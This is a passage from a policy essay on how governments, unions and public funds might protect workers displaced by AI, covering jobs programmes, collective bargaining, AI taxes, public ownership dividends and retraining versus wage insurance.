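Governments could also steer firms towards tools that make workers more useful. The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson suggest using public purchasing, investment and a tax code that treats labour and machines more equally. New York legislators have proposed taxing firms that replace workers, or denying them subsidies. Tax changes work best where people and machines cost about the same. An employer owes about $3,800 in payroll tax on a salary of $50,000. Abolishing that tax would not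 save a clerk's job if software can do her work for a third of her wage.

The government could hire people itself. In The American Prospect (2026), Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposes taxing AI to pay for a mass employment programme. Sperling (2026), a former White House economic adviser, argues in *On AI* that full employment should be the main goal and that dividends from AI distract from it. The Works Progress Administration is a large precedent, employing about 8.5 million Americans between 1935 and 1943. A public job would give people an income and something to do, but they could depend on the government more than it depended on them.

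### A say in how firms use AI

Unions can bargain over automation before it happens. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI after a long strike in 2023. The timing helped, because the studios still could not make programmes without them. Few other workers could win limits this way. Just under 6 percent of private-sector employees belong to a union, and workers in occupations more exposed to AI are less likely to be members.

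Unions have in the past won money to help people move. In the 1960s, the meatpacker Armour & Company and its unions set up an automation fund, run jointly by managers, workers and outside experts. According to Leibenluft, the people running it learned from early failures and combined retraining with help to relocate. Such funds reduced the harm from job losses but did not undo all of it. The Roosevelt Institute's *Giving Workers More Power to Bargain Over AI* (2026) calls for labour reforms to give workers more say today.

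Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes in *Solidarity Insurance for AI* that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, which would bring them into contact with workers they do not yet represent. Sweden, Denmark and Finland have long had union-linked unemployment funds and have some of the highest union membership in the world. Membership in Sweden fell sharply after the government made the funds more expensive in 2007. This is good evidence that union-linked funds attract members, but it does not show that they would give American clerks much leverage once software could do their work.

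Seats for workers on company boards are another form of worker voice. Germany stopped requiring them for small new corporations in 1994. The economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared firms founded just before and just after the change. They found that worker directors had little effect on wages and that firms with them invested more in equipment. Worker directors do not seem to deter investment, but they may do little to stop a firm from automating.

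### Owning AI, or taxing it

If income moves from wages to profits, governments will need to tax something other than wages. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* points out that displaced workers stop paying into the social insurance they now need. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) includes a scenario in which job losses are permanent and all the gains go to owners of capital. Taxes on AI could pay for benefits in that case, but they would also let a government depend less on its citizens' work.

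Public ownership could give people income that does not depend on a job. OpenAI has described a fund that would hold shares in AI companies for the public, and in its framework, Anthropic argues for giving every American an investment account. The amounts would be modest at first. If AI companies were worth $20 trillion and a public fund owned a tenth of them, paying out 4 percent a year would give each of about 270 million American adults about $300. Paying each adult $12,000 a year would take a fund of about $80 trillion, more than twice what the US economy produces in a year.

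Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests oil money, has paid residents a small yearly dividend for decades. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Voters who want a payment to survive a change of government should therefore protect the payment as well as the fund, and avoid programmes that end unless politicians renew them. Congress ended new trade aid by not renewing the programme, whereas ending Social Security would take a vote.

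Accounts in people's own names are harder for a government to cut than a yearly dividend, but Hungary's government still took over most of the country's private pension savings in 2010 and 2011. People can also lose shares by selling them. After Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, many sold them cheaply, and a small number of buyers ended up controlling much of the country's industry. A rule against selling would prevent that. Even then, a person with a few hundred dollars of AI shares has almost no say over what the companies do unless a fund votes on behalf of many owners at once.

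A shorter working week would share out the remaining work instead of the wealth. Trials have mostly involved firms that volunteered, and they measured things like output and well-being, so they provide little evidence on whether people would keep any bargaining power.

### Where retraining helps these measures and where it competes

Retraining suits younger workers, and wage insurance suits older ones, who have less time to recover the cost of a course. A government could also offer both to the same worker, as the trade scheme did for older workers who took an approved course while working at least 20 hours a week. Leibenluft would give most workers income support and training, and rely on wage insurance for older ones.

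Retraining can also support measures meant to give workers more power. A law that reserves nursing for people requires more nurses, and an electricians' union gains little from a shortage of electricians if employers respond by abandoning projects. Unions, in turn, could press employers to pay for training that workers can use at other firms, which employers have little reason to provide on their own.

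Retraining and wage insurance compete for money when budgets are fixed. A million places on a course like Per Scholas's would cost around $8 billion, about twice the rough estimate above for wage insurance. The course could raise pay for years, but only for people who pass the screening and find a vacancy. Wage insurance would reach fewer people each year, but it needs no teachers and leaves workers to find their own jobs.

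Competition between retraining and other protections for political attention may matter more. Training has support from both American parties and is central to the Trump administration's plans for AI and jobs, while union rights and limits on automation divide people. Raimondo, whose organisation RAISE US promotes retraining, argued against both slowing AI and a basic income in the Masters of Scale interview. Leibenluft reports that politicians used trade aid, which unions came to call "burial insurance", as an excuse to avoid policies that might have prevented job losses.

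Research on trade aid suggests that helping displaced workers can weaken demands for protection. Leibenluft cites Yotam Margalit's study of the 2004 presidential election, which found that job losses to foreign competition cost the governing party more votes in places where officials had refused more applications for aid. Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc found that counties with more approved applications were less likely to ask for tariffs. If retraining workers displaced by AI has the same effect, it could calm voters who would otherwise press for ownership, bargaining rights or limits on automation. Whether that is a benefit depends on whether the retraining works.
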